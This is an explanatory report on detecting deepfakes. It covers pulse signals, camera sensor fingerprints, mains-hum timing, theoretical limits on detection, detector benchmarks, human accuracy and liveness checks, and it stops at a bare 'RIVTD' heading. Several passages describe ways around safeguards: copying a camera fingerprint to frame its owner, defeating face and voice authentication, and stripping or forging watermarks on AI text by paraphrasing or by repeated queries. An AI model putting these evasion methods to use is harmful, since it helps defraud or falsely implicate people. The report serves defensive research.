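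The fakes carried the pulse of the person in the driving video, whose face had been replaced. Heart rates extracted from genuine videos were off by 1.80 beats a minute on average. Compared with that person's actual heart rate, those extracted from the fakes were off by 1.85 for the main set and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive. Changes in heart rate over time also followed the driving video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the main set and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. A face swap rebuilds the face from each real frame in turn, so it apparently preserves some of the slight colour changes caused by the pulse.

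Fraunhofer HHI, the researchers' institute, said in its press release *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) that the patterns "matched exactly", which is too strong for a median correlation of 0.55. The pulse in the fakes was also weaker than in the originals. The recordings suited the method, with a good camera, steady light and people who barely moved. On FaceForensics++, an older public collection of compressed videos, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.91, and the extracted heart rate was often implausible even for genuine footage. So a clear pulse may be measurable in a sharp video of a swapped face but not in a poor video call with a real person.

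How well the original pulse survives in a fake depends on how the fake was made. In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) took 198 videos of 81 people whose pulse a contact sensor had recorded, and made 594 face swaps and 594 motion transfers, in which another person's movements drive the face. The heart rate extracted from the video was off by 3.1 beats a minute in the real videos, 5.7 in the face swaps and 12.5 in the motion transfers. They compared every fake with the pulse of the person whose face appears in the original recording, so a motion transfer that had picked up the pulse of the person supplying the movements would also count as wrong. The 12.5 figure therefore shows that the original pulse mostly disappears in motion transfers, but they may still carry the other person's pulse.

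In *A Comprehensive Review of Deepfake Detection Techniques Utilizing Remote Photoplethysmography*, Kammari, Khanna and colleagues (2025) still call rPPG a powerful tool because deepfakes often fail to reproduce physiological signals. That is probably true of some animated portraits, but it is a poor guide to face swaps.

### Mapping blood flow across the face

Seibold and colleagues proposed a fix in the same paper. Blood doesn't reach the whole face at once or in equal amounts, so in a genuine video the pulse's strength and timing should vary across the face in a way that fits human anatomy. A swapped face might have the right overall rhythm but show the pulse in the wrong places. A neural network trained on maps of this variation from some of their videos reached an AUC of 0.874. The researchers call the result preliminary and say that an attacker might try to mimic blood-flow patterns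 too.

The security writer Bruce Schneier expected the same. In *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025), he quoted the proposal and added, "And the AI models will start mimicking that."

Some of the data that could help someone fake a pulse in video is already public. Companies and hospitals want software that reads a patient's pulse from video, and the researchers who train it are short of data. Rohr and colleagues therefore filmed 15 people from 23 viewpoints and published maps of the strength and timing of the pulse across the face, partly so that others could make synthetic videos with realistic blood flow. The sample is narrow, since all 15 were healthy adults aged 21 to 39, and making a convincing deepfake takes more than a map. But the people who know most about the pulse in real faces have good medical reasons to publish what they know. Seibold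 and colleagues also cite work from 2019 that built pulse signals into synthetic faces, and work from 2022 that altered the pulse in existing video.

### Does fully generated video have a pulse?

A talking-face generator animates a single still photograph to match a soundtrack. It uses no driving video, so its output should not inherit a heartbeat, as *PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) argued in July 2026. Harraq and Aldwairi knew of no talking-face generator that models the heart, and their detector reached an AUC of 0.826 using only the extracted pulse signal.

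Four months later, the same two researchers published *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026), which undercuts the explanation. They used Celeb-DF++, a collection of celebrity videos with fakes from 22 methods. The crude CHROM method separated talking-face fakes from real videos almost perfectly, scoring 0.998, while a modern neural network built to measure pulses scored only 0.869. If the detectors were relying on a heartbeat, the network should have done better, so the researchers ran CHROM on parts of the picture that have no blood in them.

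| Kind of fake | Face | Background | Face, with frames in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking face | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.521 |
| Face reenactment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.505 |
| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.496 |

The detectors worked as well on the wall behind the speaker as on the face. Shuffling the frames destroyed the signal, so the detectors were responding to how colour changes from one frame to the next. Most of the useful information lay at frequencies above the heart-rate range. When Harraq and Aldwairi filtered the fastest flicker out of the fakes' colour signals, 97% of the fakes passed as real, and adding such flicker to genuine signals made 99.8% of them look fake. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share that passed only from 2.0% to 2.5%.

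Harraq and Aldwairi then used two generators to animate the first frames of real videos. The results flickered in the same way. Rebuilding each frame from itself added almost no flicker, which suggests that the flicker comes from making a sequence out of one still. They guess that each new frame has its own small colour errors, unrelated to those in the frame before.

The flicker does differ between those fakes and those recordings, but it is a poor basis for accusing someone of faking a video. The face detector trained on Celeb-DF++ labelled 99.1% of the genuine videos in FaceForensics++ as fake, because it had largely learned to recognise the collection its real videos came from. The blood-flow maps may have the same problem, since a score of 0.874 doesn't show that the trained network was using blood flow.

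This doesn't prove that generated faces have a plausible pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi had no true heart rates to compare with, and say only that the detectors don't rely mainly on a pulse. The fakes they tested were mostly animated portraits and face swaps, so full scenes from a text-to-video model could give different results.

### The camera's fingerprint

Photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), the sensor's fixed noise pattern, has a much stronger record than the pulse. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan proposed it as a camera fingerprint in 2006, and forensic laboratories have used it in casework since. It has a narrower use, which is to test whether a particular camera took a particular picture. Unlike signing data in the sensor, it doesn't require the manufacturer's help.

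The usual model of a recorded image is Y = X + X·K + Θ, where X is the image a perfect sensor would record, K is the sensor's fingerprint, and Θ is all other noise. A pixel with K = 0.01 reads 1% high, so it records 202 for a true 200 and 101 for a true 100. Because K multiplies the light, the fingerprint is strongest in bright areas and vanishes in black ones.

To estimate the sensor's pattern, an examiner collects pictures known to come from the camera, often a few dozen. Software smooths each picture and subtracts the result from the original, leaving a residue W that contains the pattern, random noise and some detail from the scene. The estimate for each pixel is the sum of W·Y over all the pictures divided by the sum of Y², where Y is the pixel's value in the original picture. Combining many pictures reduces the random noise but keeps the pattern, which is the same in each one.

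The examiner then measures how well the residue of the questioned image correlates with the estimated pattern. Repeating the comparison with the pattern shifted out of place shows how much correlation arises by chance. The score, called peak-to-correlation energy, is the squared correlation at the true alignment divided by the average squared correlation at the wrong ones. A score of 60, the threshold for a match, means that the correlation at the true alignment is nearly eight times the typical chance value. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, cite a test of that threshold on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. The threshold wrongly matched about one image in 100,000 and found 97.6% of the true matches.

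### Why phones produce false matches

Those figures are for cameras that record roughly what the sensor measured. Phones now process their pictures heavily, and some of that processing leaves the same mark in pictures from different phones. In 2021 Iuliani and colleagues reported that the standard test confused different phones of the same model, including three people's iPhone 11 Pros.

Vázquez-Padín and colleagues traced the iPhone errors to portrait mode, which keeps a person sharp and blurs the background in software. Blurring removes the natural grain, so Apple's software adds artificial noise to keep the background from looking unnaturally clean next to the face. The noise's strength varies with the brightness of the scene and the camera's ISO setting, but its pattern is the same on all iPhones of a given model and iOS version. This shared pattern is stronger than the faint fingerprint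 of each phone's sensor.

One of the three owners had only portrait pictures in the dataset. Other people's portraits matched that owner's fingerprint, but their ordinary photos did not. Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the false matches scored far above it. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues estimated Apple's pattern and masked the affected areas before comparing, which significantly reduced the false matches. Examiners can also use the original picture without the blur, if the owner still has it.

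The problem extends beyond one shooting mode. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found processing patterns that cause false matches in several Galaxy S and A phones, and showed that raw images, which skip most of the processing, avoid them. Butora and Bas had traced similar errors in pictures from professional cameras to a pattern that Adobe's software adds when it develops raw files.

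Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones with their default processing. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1, the researchers had to raise the threshold from 60 to 1,527 to hold false matches to 5%, and the test then found only 11.2% of the true matches. To correct for this, they also score the image against other phones of the same model and software, and subtract the average of those scores. If a picture scores 1,600 against the suspect's phone and averages 1,500 against the others, its corrected score is 100, which would count as a match because the corrected threshold for that phone was 59.

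The correction raised the share of true matches found to 93.8%. Gains on Google and Samsung phones were smaller, and on the Pixel 10 Pro the share rose only from 50.8% to 60%. So the fingerprint survives, at least on the iPhone, beneath a layer that all phones of the same model share. But Loison and colleagues had at most six phones in each group, and their method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates. A 5% rate of false matches is also far too high for a criminal case, and they say the method isn't ready for casework.

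### Copying a fingerprint, and catching the copy

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen showed in 2011 that a camera's sensor-noise fingerprint can be forged. Someone with enough pictures from a camera, such as photos its owner has posted publicly, can estimate the pattern as an examiner would and add it to an unrelated image, which then appears to come from that camera. The attack needs ordinary computing power and no access to the camera, so the main difficulty is finding enough suitable pictures. An attacker might use this to frame the owner.

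The same paper offered a defence called the triangle test. A copied fingerprint also contains leftover noise from the pictures the forger used. The forgery's noise therefore matches the noise in those pictures more closely than a shared camera would explain, and an examiner who has the pictures can measure the extra similarity.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, evaluated both the attack and the triangle test used to detect it on 100 simulated cases. Every forgery reached the matching threshold without visible damage. The triangle test separated forgeries from innocent images with an AUC of 0.999, and caught every forgery when Geradts allowed 5% false alarms. A textbook cut-off would have flagged 13% of the innocent images, so the laboratory has to set the threshold on comparable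 images. The simulated sensors were also simpler than those in real phones, and Geradts warns against using the thresholds in casework.

The triangle test is weaker against newer copying methods. SpoC, published in 2021, uses a generative network to give an image the traces of a chosen camera model, and later work has transferred fingerprints to AI-generated pictures. The test relies on a link between the forgery and specific photos, which a network that has learned the traces may not leave. Geradts describes finding an equally explainable test for learned copies as an open problem. Researchers have also published several ways of removing fingerprints, so a missing fingerprint is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

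Better detection of copied fingerprints won't help against re-recording, because a fake photographed from a screen carries the camera's genuine fingerprint. A match is evidence of which camera took the picture, but the examiner needs other evidence that the scene was real.

### The hum of the power grid

Mains electricity alternates about 50 times a second in most of the world and about 60 times in the Americas. The frequency drops slightly when people use more power than the power stations are supplying, and rises when demand falls. This drift is the same at every socket on a connected grid, so its slow, irregular pattern can identify the time. Forensic examiners call this signal the electric network frequency.

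Recorders pick up traces of the mains supply by accident. A microphone near mains equipment records a faint hum. Mains-powered lamps flicker at twice the grid frequency, 100 or 120 times a second, which is too fast for a camera taking 25 pictures a second to track from frame to frame. But most video cameras read their sensor one row at a time, so different rows record the lamp at different points in its cycle and the flicker appears as very faint bands.

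Catalin Grigoras developed the method for audio, and Garg, Varna and Wu applied it to video in 2011. The examiner plots the frequency of the hum second by second, and software slides that line along a log of the grid's frequency, calculating the correlation at each position. The position with the highest correlation is the likely time of recording. Correlation depends on the lines' rises and falls, not on their average level, so the match still works if the recorder's clock runs slightly fast.

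Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, tested how much recording an examiner needs, using data from the Central China grid. The grid's drift is slow, and short stretches of it look alike. With the hum at about 1/300 of the power of the other sound, they found:

| Length of recording | Log searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour | Right about half the time |
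| 5 minutes | Up to 3 weeks | Right about 90% of the time |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | Always right |

When the hum had less than about a thousandth of the power of the other sound, none of the recording lengths the researchers tried helped. They recommend using more than five minutes of recording and searching as little of the log as possible. A claimed time helps a great deal, because the examiner only has to check one place in the log. The method is close to useless for a ten-second clip, the length of many viral videos.

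### Can a fake hum?

Some researchers still treat the trace as nearly unforgeable. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls it "virtually impossible to forge" because the recording is bound to its physical surroundings.

In *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, Wyton and Rehman (2026) found flicker as prominent in generated clips as in real footage (AUC 0.51), though they had hoped generated video would lack it. Their companion paper, *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026), attributes this to small brightness changes between frames, caused by automatic exposure or video compression, which repeat at multiples of the frame rate. Four times 25 frames per second gives 100 Hz, and five times 24 gives 120 Hz, the same frequencies examiners check for lamp flicker.

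All 100 clips from StepVideo, which generates video at 25 frames a second, appeared to come from a country with 50 Hz mains. Of the clips from Sora, which generates video at 30 frames a second, 99% appeared to come from a 60 Hz country. Footage from real cameras has the same problem. In a closer analysis of 346 clips at the common frame rates, the frame rate predicted the test's result every time. The generators hadn't learned to imitate the grid's signal, and the test had been measuring frame rate instead.

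Mains hum is worth much as evidence only when it matches an independent log of the grid's frequency. Wyton and Rehman could verify a claimed time with an AUC of 1.0 on audio recordings with a usable trace, and could place an unknown recording to within about a second in a 24-hour log. But only 38% of the recordings gave a usable trace, and the AUC over all 40 was 0.774. Battery-powered equipment outdoors may record no hum at all, and sharing platforms weaken any hum that was recorded, so a missing trace doesn't suggest a fake.

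The hum also can't reveal later changes to the picture, because a face swap on genuine footage keeps the genuine hum. Wyton and Rehman tried to fill this gap by adding tests of the pulse, lip movements, the image and the file's metadata. Each test was weak for its own reasons, and combining them didn't produce a strong one. On a set of unfamiliar clips that included face swaps, the complete system was right 52% of the time and wrongly labeled 37% of the genuine videos as fake.

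Wyton and Rehman assume that an attacker can't reproduce the grid's drift for the claimed time and place, and they exclude attackers who add genuine hum recorded on the right grid at the right time. That assumption is fair for a generator working alone but weaker for a person who prepares a fake after the event, when the drift can be looked up. The UK and continental Europe have public records of it, and anyone can log their own grid with a small transformer and a computer. Access to records is restricted in the United States, and China publishes none, which limits the examiner at least as much as the forger.

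## How well could any test of the file alone ever work?

Shadows, heartbeats and sensor noise each fail in their own way, and any passive cue found in the future will also face a mathematical limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best score that any detector could reach. Although the paper is about text, its proof holds for any two sources of data, so it also applies to photographs, video and sound.

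### How far apart are fakes and genuine files?

How well a test can work depends on how much fakes and genuine files overlap. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap that any test, however complicated, can achieve between the share of fakes it flags and the share of genuine files it flags. If the best test flags 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine recordings, TV is 0.5. If a generator produced every possible file exactly as often as the real world does, TV would be 0 and no test would help. If no file could come from both the generator and the real world, TV would be 1.

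For any detector that examines only the file, the share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of genuine files it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of genuine and fake files. With a TV of 0.5, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine files can catch at most 51% of fakes.

AUROC, the full name of the AUC scores in earlier sections, stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an analyst moves the detector's threshold from strict to lax and plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine files flagged. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The curve can rise above the diagonal by TV at most, which would add a band of area TV. But nobody can catch more than 100% of fakes, and that cuts a triangle of area TV²/2 off the band's top corner. This leaves:

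AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. For a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes a detector can catch while flagging 1% of genuine files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A bank or a news desk should care more about the last column, because most of the files it checks are genuine.

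### Will better generators close the gap?

The theorem doesn't give the value of TV for any actual generator. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, but they call this an assumption. They tested it on an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and found that TV was lower for larger networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a text model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups to make the estimate manageable, and TV again fell with size. Both results support their argument, but they are weak evidence about a video generator in 2026.

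There are decent reasons to expect TV to stay well above zero, at least for files straight from the camera. A photograph has millions of pixels, and any regular difference between real and generated images counts toward TV, even one that no viewer could see. Qiu (2026) notes in *From Pixels to Prompts* that a generator learns to match finished images without reproducing the effects of the lens, sensor and camera processing on a real photograph.

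The theorem describes detectors built with complete knowledge of both sources, while real detectors are trained on examples. A real detector that performs poorly is therefore weak evidence that TV is small, but one that performs well proves that TV is large, at least for the files in the test.

### Checking many files from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the theorem in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but replied that verifiers often have more than one sample. If n independent samples come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between collections from the two sources approaches 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−nC), where C measures how much the sources differ per sample. They estimate that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving it means collecting four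 times as many.

In a hard case, with a TV of 0.1, the best test might flag 55% of an AI account's posts and 45% of a person's. The result for one post is nearly useless. Over 400 independent posts, the test would flag an average of 220 for the AI account and 180 for the person, and either total would typically vary by about 10 by chance. A cut-off at 200 would misjudge only about 2% of accounts.

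In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. That probably overstates the gain. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. Still, more text does help, and other detectors in the paper also improved with longer text.

How much this helps depends on what the verifier has:

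- **One photo.** Software can cut it into hundreds of patches and pool them, which works if the generator leaves the same faint flaw everywhere. But the patches share one scene and one round of compression, so they repeat much of the same evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues' formula for related samples requires more of them.
- **One long video.** Ten minutes at 25 frames a second gives 15,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly copies. Length helps most with signals that unfold over time, such as mains hum. It can also hurt, because a single altered sentence in a long genuine speech nearly disappears in an average over the whole file.
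- **One account's whole output.** This is the best case, and a social media account was Chakraborty and colleagues' own example. The samples still need to come from one source. If only one post in ten is AI-made, the distance per post falls to a tenth, and the verifier may need up to a hundred times as many posts.

Even a confident verdict on an account doesn't settle whether a particular clip is fake. Pooling evidence from many clips helps a platform look for networks of bots, but it does little for a news desk with one clip of an explosion from a new account, or for a bank chairman who receives one call in a cloned voice.

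### Detectors on fakes in circulation

In practice, detectors have mostly done much worse outside the collections their developers trained and tested them on. The standard demonstration, though now dated, is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The AUC of openly available detectors was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on older academic collections. One video detector's AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.63.

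The best commercial products were right on 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure is generous because, when labellers found no reliable source for a clip, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Chandra and colleagues estimated that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy, since their trained labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of files. But the labellers also searched for the original footage, read fact checks and compared clips with full-length videos, so the 90% partly measures what evidence outside the file adds.

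Scores on the same collection have since risen. *Revisiting Simple Baselines For In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) retrained an older, simple image detector and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the product of their company, BitMind, which trains on a constant supply of new fakes. It reached an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, but it caught only 24% of the fake videos when the false alarm rate was fixed at 1%.

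### Generators the detector has never seen

Some detectors rely on simple pixel statistics. Qiu started with 15, including average colour saturation, the sharpness of edges and the strength of the noise left after smoothing, and kept the five that separated real from generated images most consistently. A detector that combined those five with a vision-language model, which links pictures to text, was right 97.2% of the time across eight generators, all from 2023 or earlier.

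Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a test from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, with 126,600 generated images and as many real ones. Most of the 15 published detectors they ran as released scored close to 50%, and three caught 0.2% of the fakes or fewer. Four detectors appear in both studies:

| Detector | Eight older generators (Qiu) | 26 recent generators, as released (Ding and colleagues) | 26 recent generators, after retraining |
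|---|---|---|---|
| IAPL | 96.7% | 38.8% | 82.8% |
| UniFD | 88.8% | 52.9% | 78.5% |
| NPR | 88.6% | 51.8% | 70.5% |
| FreqNet | 86.8% | 55.4% | 67.2% |

Qiu chose the best threshold for each detector before scoring it. This may explain a little of the drop but can't explain most of it, because Ding and colleagues found that the released detectors barely separated real from fake at any threshold.

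Retraining on a small sample of the new images helped a great deal. Ding and colleagues' own detector, which combines pixel statistics with frequency analysis, reached 88.5% accuracy. It caught 87.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real images, so TV for that collection must be at least about 0.77, and the theorem isn't what limits detectors there.

The same trained detector was right only 69.8% and 68.3% of the time on two other collections. Some of that 0.77 may therefore reflect how the researchers assembled their set, since all the real images came from a single web collection.

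A generator's age alone doesn't determine how hard its images are to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (published in 2026) reports that B-Free, a detector used as released, was right 98.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 96.9% on the much newer Seedream, but only 72.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. Ding and colleagues' detector, which had trained on images from GPT-Image-1.5, ranked such images against real ones almost perfectly, so they do contain flaws that a detector can learn from examples.

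So the forger's advantage is largely temporary and lasts until the defenders retrain, though a later update doesn't help a verifier who has to decide today. Miyachi and Uys tested their detector on fakes from generators that were not in the November version's training data. Later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

### After compression

Retraining a detector can't always make up for what compression removes. If an app processes fakes and genuine files in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between them can't rise, because any test of the compressed copy could also be run on the original by compressing it first. A forger can therefore release only a small, heavily compressed copy, and a verifier who rejected it for being compressed would also have to reject most of what people send each other.

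On one collection, the AUC of BitMind's image detector fell from 0.936 on the original files to 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Video as Natural Augmentation*, found larger drops when they tested image detectors on video frames. NPR fell from 80.3% on images to 51.7% on video, and B-Free from 91.2% to 70.6%. Blur, resizing and video compression remove the fine detail in which generated pictures differ most from photographs.

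Much of this loss was recoverable. A detector that Li and colleagues trained on both images and video averaged 90.4% on video and 92.9% on collections from the internet. The older detectors had relied on detail that video removes, but other differences survived. It is less clear how much survives when a clip is shared several times at low quality, as most viral clips are.

### How well do people do?

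People can't be relied on to catch the fakes a test misses. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found an overall accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its literature search ended in October 2024, so it leaves out the newest generators. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a 2026 study of crowdsourced detection, cites the meta-analysis as also finding that people identify fake videos less accurately than genuine ones and that brief training helps only modestly.

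*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 people on two older collections of fake videos with sound. Their accuracy was 63.3% on one collection and 59.5% on the other, and rose to about 68% on both after feedback. Across both rounds, participants were about 12 percentage points more confident than their accuracy justified, which is dangerous when someone is deciding whether to approve a payment.

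In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (a 2026 comparison of people and software), however, human raters reached an AUC of 0.93 on videos and beat every automated detector. The researchers averaged the participants' ratings for each video before scoring them, which cancels individual mistakes much as pooling many posts does. A panel of attentive viewers may be well worth having for an important video, but an employee alone on a call doesn't have one.

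### What a secret changes

The theorem still holds when the verifier knows something that the forger doesn't, but it no longer limits detection much. Suppose a camera attaches to each picture a 128-bit code, computed from the picture and a secret key that the verifier also has. The code is right on every genuine file. A forger without the key can only guess it, with one chance in about 340 trillion trillion trillion of being right. TV is therefore practically 1, however realistic the fakes are.

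Digital signatures give much the same protection without the verifier holding the secret, but a forger with unlimited computing power could recover the private key. In a live challenge, the secret is the question that the verifier hasn't yet asked. Coded light puts the secret in the lighting of the scene itself.

It matters whether the secret is in the fakes or in the genuine files. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI developer puts into a model's output, can also push TV close to 1. But a forger wants to remove a watermark from a fake. In their tests, repeated paraphrasing by another AI model cut the share of watermarked passages that the detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%, with false alarms at 1%. If genuine files carry the mark instead, the forger gains nothing by removing it and has to produce a valid one.

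Someone may be able to forge a watermark if it reveals too much of its pattern. After a million queries to a watermarked model, Sadasivan and colleagues had learned enough of the pattern to write passages that the detector mistook for the model's own. Cryptographers design digital signatures so that collecting any number of them doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

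## Can a live check tell a person at the camera from a real-time fake?

In a live check, the service makes a request that the person can't know in advance. This stops a recording like the one in the Hong Kong meeting, but an impostor using a real-time face swap is a live person and can do almost anything the service asks.

Most remote identity checks combine liveness detection with face matching, which compares the selfie with a trusted photo such as the one in a passport. A real-time face swap can pass both tests because it puts the victim's face on a live impostor. Liveness detection can catch the swap only by measuring something that the software damages when it replaces one face with another.

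### What each check measures

The least intrusive check is passive software that analyses an ordinary selfie or short clip to test whether the light came from skin or from a flat copy of a face. Paper and screens reflect light differently from skin, and their edges may show in the frame. A screen's pixel grid can also interfere with the sensor's. If each screen pixel covers 1.05 sensor pixels, the two grids drift in and out of alignment, and faint bands appear 21 sensor pixels apart. These signs don't expose an injected face swap, which involves no paper or screen, so the software has to find traces of the swap itself. Compression weakens those traces, and better generators leave fewer of them.

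Movement checks ask the user to blink, turn their head or bring the phone closer. Bringing the phone closer tests whether the face is solid, because a printed face keeps the same proportions at any distance. Suppose a real person's ears are 12 cm further from the phone than the tip of the nose. The camera magnifies the nose 72/60 = 1.2 times as much as the ears when the phone is 60 cm from the nose, and 42/30 = 1.4 times as much at 30 cm.

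Pan and colleagues used blinking to reject photographs as early as 2007. In 2016 Xu and colleagues at the University of North Carolina built virtual 3D heads from volunteers' photos and tested them on five commercial face-login products. Heads built from social media photos beat four of the five, with success rates between 55% and 85%. Passing such checks is easier with a real-time face swap, because the impostor's own head moves on command and has the right perspective. Large turns are harder to fake, because the software has fewer facial features to track in profile.

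Some apps flash a random sequence of colours on the phone's screen and test whether the face reflects them in the right order. Tang and colleagues published a well-known version, Face Flashing, in 2018. The brightness of the reflection also depends on the face's shape. Light from a small source weakens with the square of distance, so if the nose is 30 cm from the screen, ears at 42 cm receive about half as much light as the nose, and a wall at 1.5 metres receives a twenty-fifth as much. A flat photo also reflects the colours, but almost evenly.

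The flashes fall on the impostor's real face, and a good face swap tries to keep the lighting of the original footage. The test therefore depends on how accurately and quickly the software transfers a fast change of colour to the new face. A phone app can measure the delay fairly well, to within a few hundredths of a second, using a screen that refreshes 60 times a second and a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Bright sunlight can wash out the flashes, so a verifier also has to decide how to handle honest people who are outdoors.

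Depth sensors measure the shape of the face directly. A time-of-flight sensor sends out infrared light and times its return. A feature 1 cm further away returns the light 67 trillionths of a second later, so the sensor averages many pulses. Other sensors project a pattern of dots and calculate the shape from how the dots shift. Apple's Face ID, introduced in 2017, projects more than 30,000 infrared dots. That November, the Vietnamese security company Bkav showed a mask, made from about $150 of materials, unlocking an iPhone X.

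Depth is one of the better live signals because a face swap that changes only the colour video doesn't produce matching depth data. But an attacker who controls the phone's software may be able to replace the depth data as well, unless the hardware protects them on the way to the verifier. Many phones and almost all laptops also lack a suitable sensor. When a bank's app uses the phone's own face unlock, the check confirms only that the face enrolled on that phone is present, which helps with a returning customer but doesn't identify a new one.

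### Challenges during a video call

Someone verifying a caller over video usually has no access to the caller's sensors and sees only what the network delivers. Compression blurs fine detail, and connection delays vary enough to hide the extra time a face swap takes. The verifier can still ask the caller to do something that would be awkward for a face swap to reproduce.

Asking for unpredictable words is a weak check because it stops a prepared clip but not a live impostor, who can speak the words while face-swap software copies the mouth movements and a voice converter changes the sound. Physical requests are harder for the software to handle. When a hand passes in front of the face, the software has to separate the two in every frame. Pressing a finger into a cheek deforms the skin in a way that the software may not have learned.

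Mittal, Hegde and Memon tested this idea in GOTCHA (2024). They recorded people performing eight challenges and ran the recordings through face-swap software, and the challenges consistently and visibly degraded the fakes. Human judges separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.886, and an automatic score reached 0.801. Those results are good for a method that needs no special equipment, but they apply to the software of the time, and developers can train on footage of hands crossing faces as they once did with closed eyes. An AUC of that size also leaves many errors at any threshold, so one odd-looking frame is only a reason to call the person back on a known number.

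Light also works as a check in video calls. In 2022 Gerstner and Farid proposed changing the colour on the participants' screens and measuring whether each face changed with it. A junior employee may be reluctant to ask a chief executive to poke their own cheek, even when they suspect a fake, and this method avoids the request. It requires the other person to be close to a fairly bright screen.

### Voices on the telephone

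A phone call gives the verifier less evidence than a camera does. An ordinary call carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it loses much of the detail that might reveal a synthetic voice. Some banks compare a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, a numerical summary of how that customer sounds. The shape of the throat, mouth and nose gives each voice its resonances, but a voice clone imitates those resonances directly, and public recordings often provide enough speech to train one.

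In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account by playing an AI copy of his voice. The same year, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published an attack on voice authentication systems that also try to detect synthetic speech. The attack beat some of the simpler systems 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, a single four-second attempt succeeded 10% of the time, and the success rate passed 40% after less than thirty seconds of attempts.

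Challenges also help with voices. PITCH (Mittal and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 challenges based on how people hear and speak, using 100 volunteers and clones of their voices. A detector that analysed the replies reached an AUC of 0.887. On a harder, balanced selection of the clips, people alone were right 72.6% of the time and the machine 87.7%. People who saw the machine's warning but made the final decision themselves were right 84.5% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. That arrangement may still be sensible for phone calls, because software acting alone could hang up on a relative in distress.

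### The 2023 baseline for passive software

Laboratory results show what an attack or a defence can do, but a buyer needs to know how products compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first large comparison of passive face checks, testing 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 genuine ones (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*).

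Detecting photos and replayed videos was close to a solved problem. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine images, four algorithms missed none of these attacks. When the testers zoomed in so that the tablet's edge and the hands holding it were out of view, every algorithm did worse, some much worse. The software had evidently learned to rely partly on seeing a tablet in somebody's hands. The best algorithm still missed only 0.5% of the zoomed attacks.

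The best developers also had little trouble detecting silicone masks, but they struggled with some other attacks. The best algorithm missed 13% of attacks of one type, and cutting that to 1% would have meant rejecting a fifth of genuine users. Descriptions of all the attacks were already public, but NIST didn't say which ones most developers handled badly, to discourage them from tuning their software to particular attacks. For every type of impersonation, combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single one. Many algorithms also improved when they received video instead of a still.

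The test covered only software that reads finished pictures. It had no depth sensors, flashing lights or requests to move, and no injection attacks.

### RIVTD

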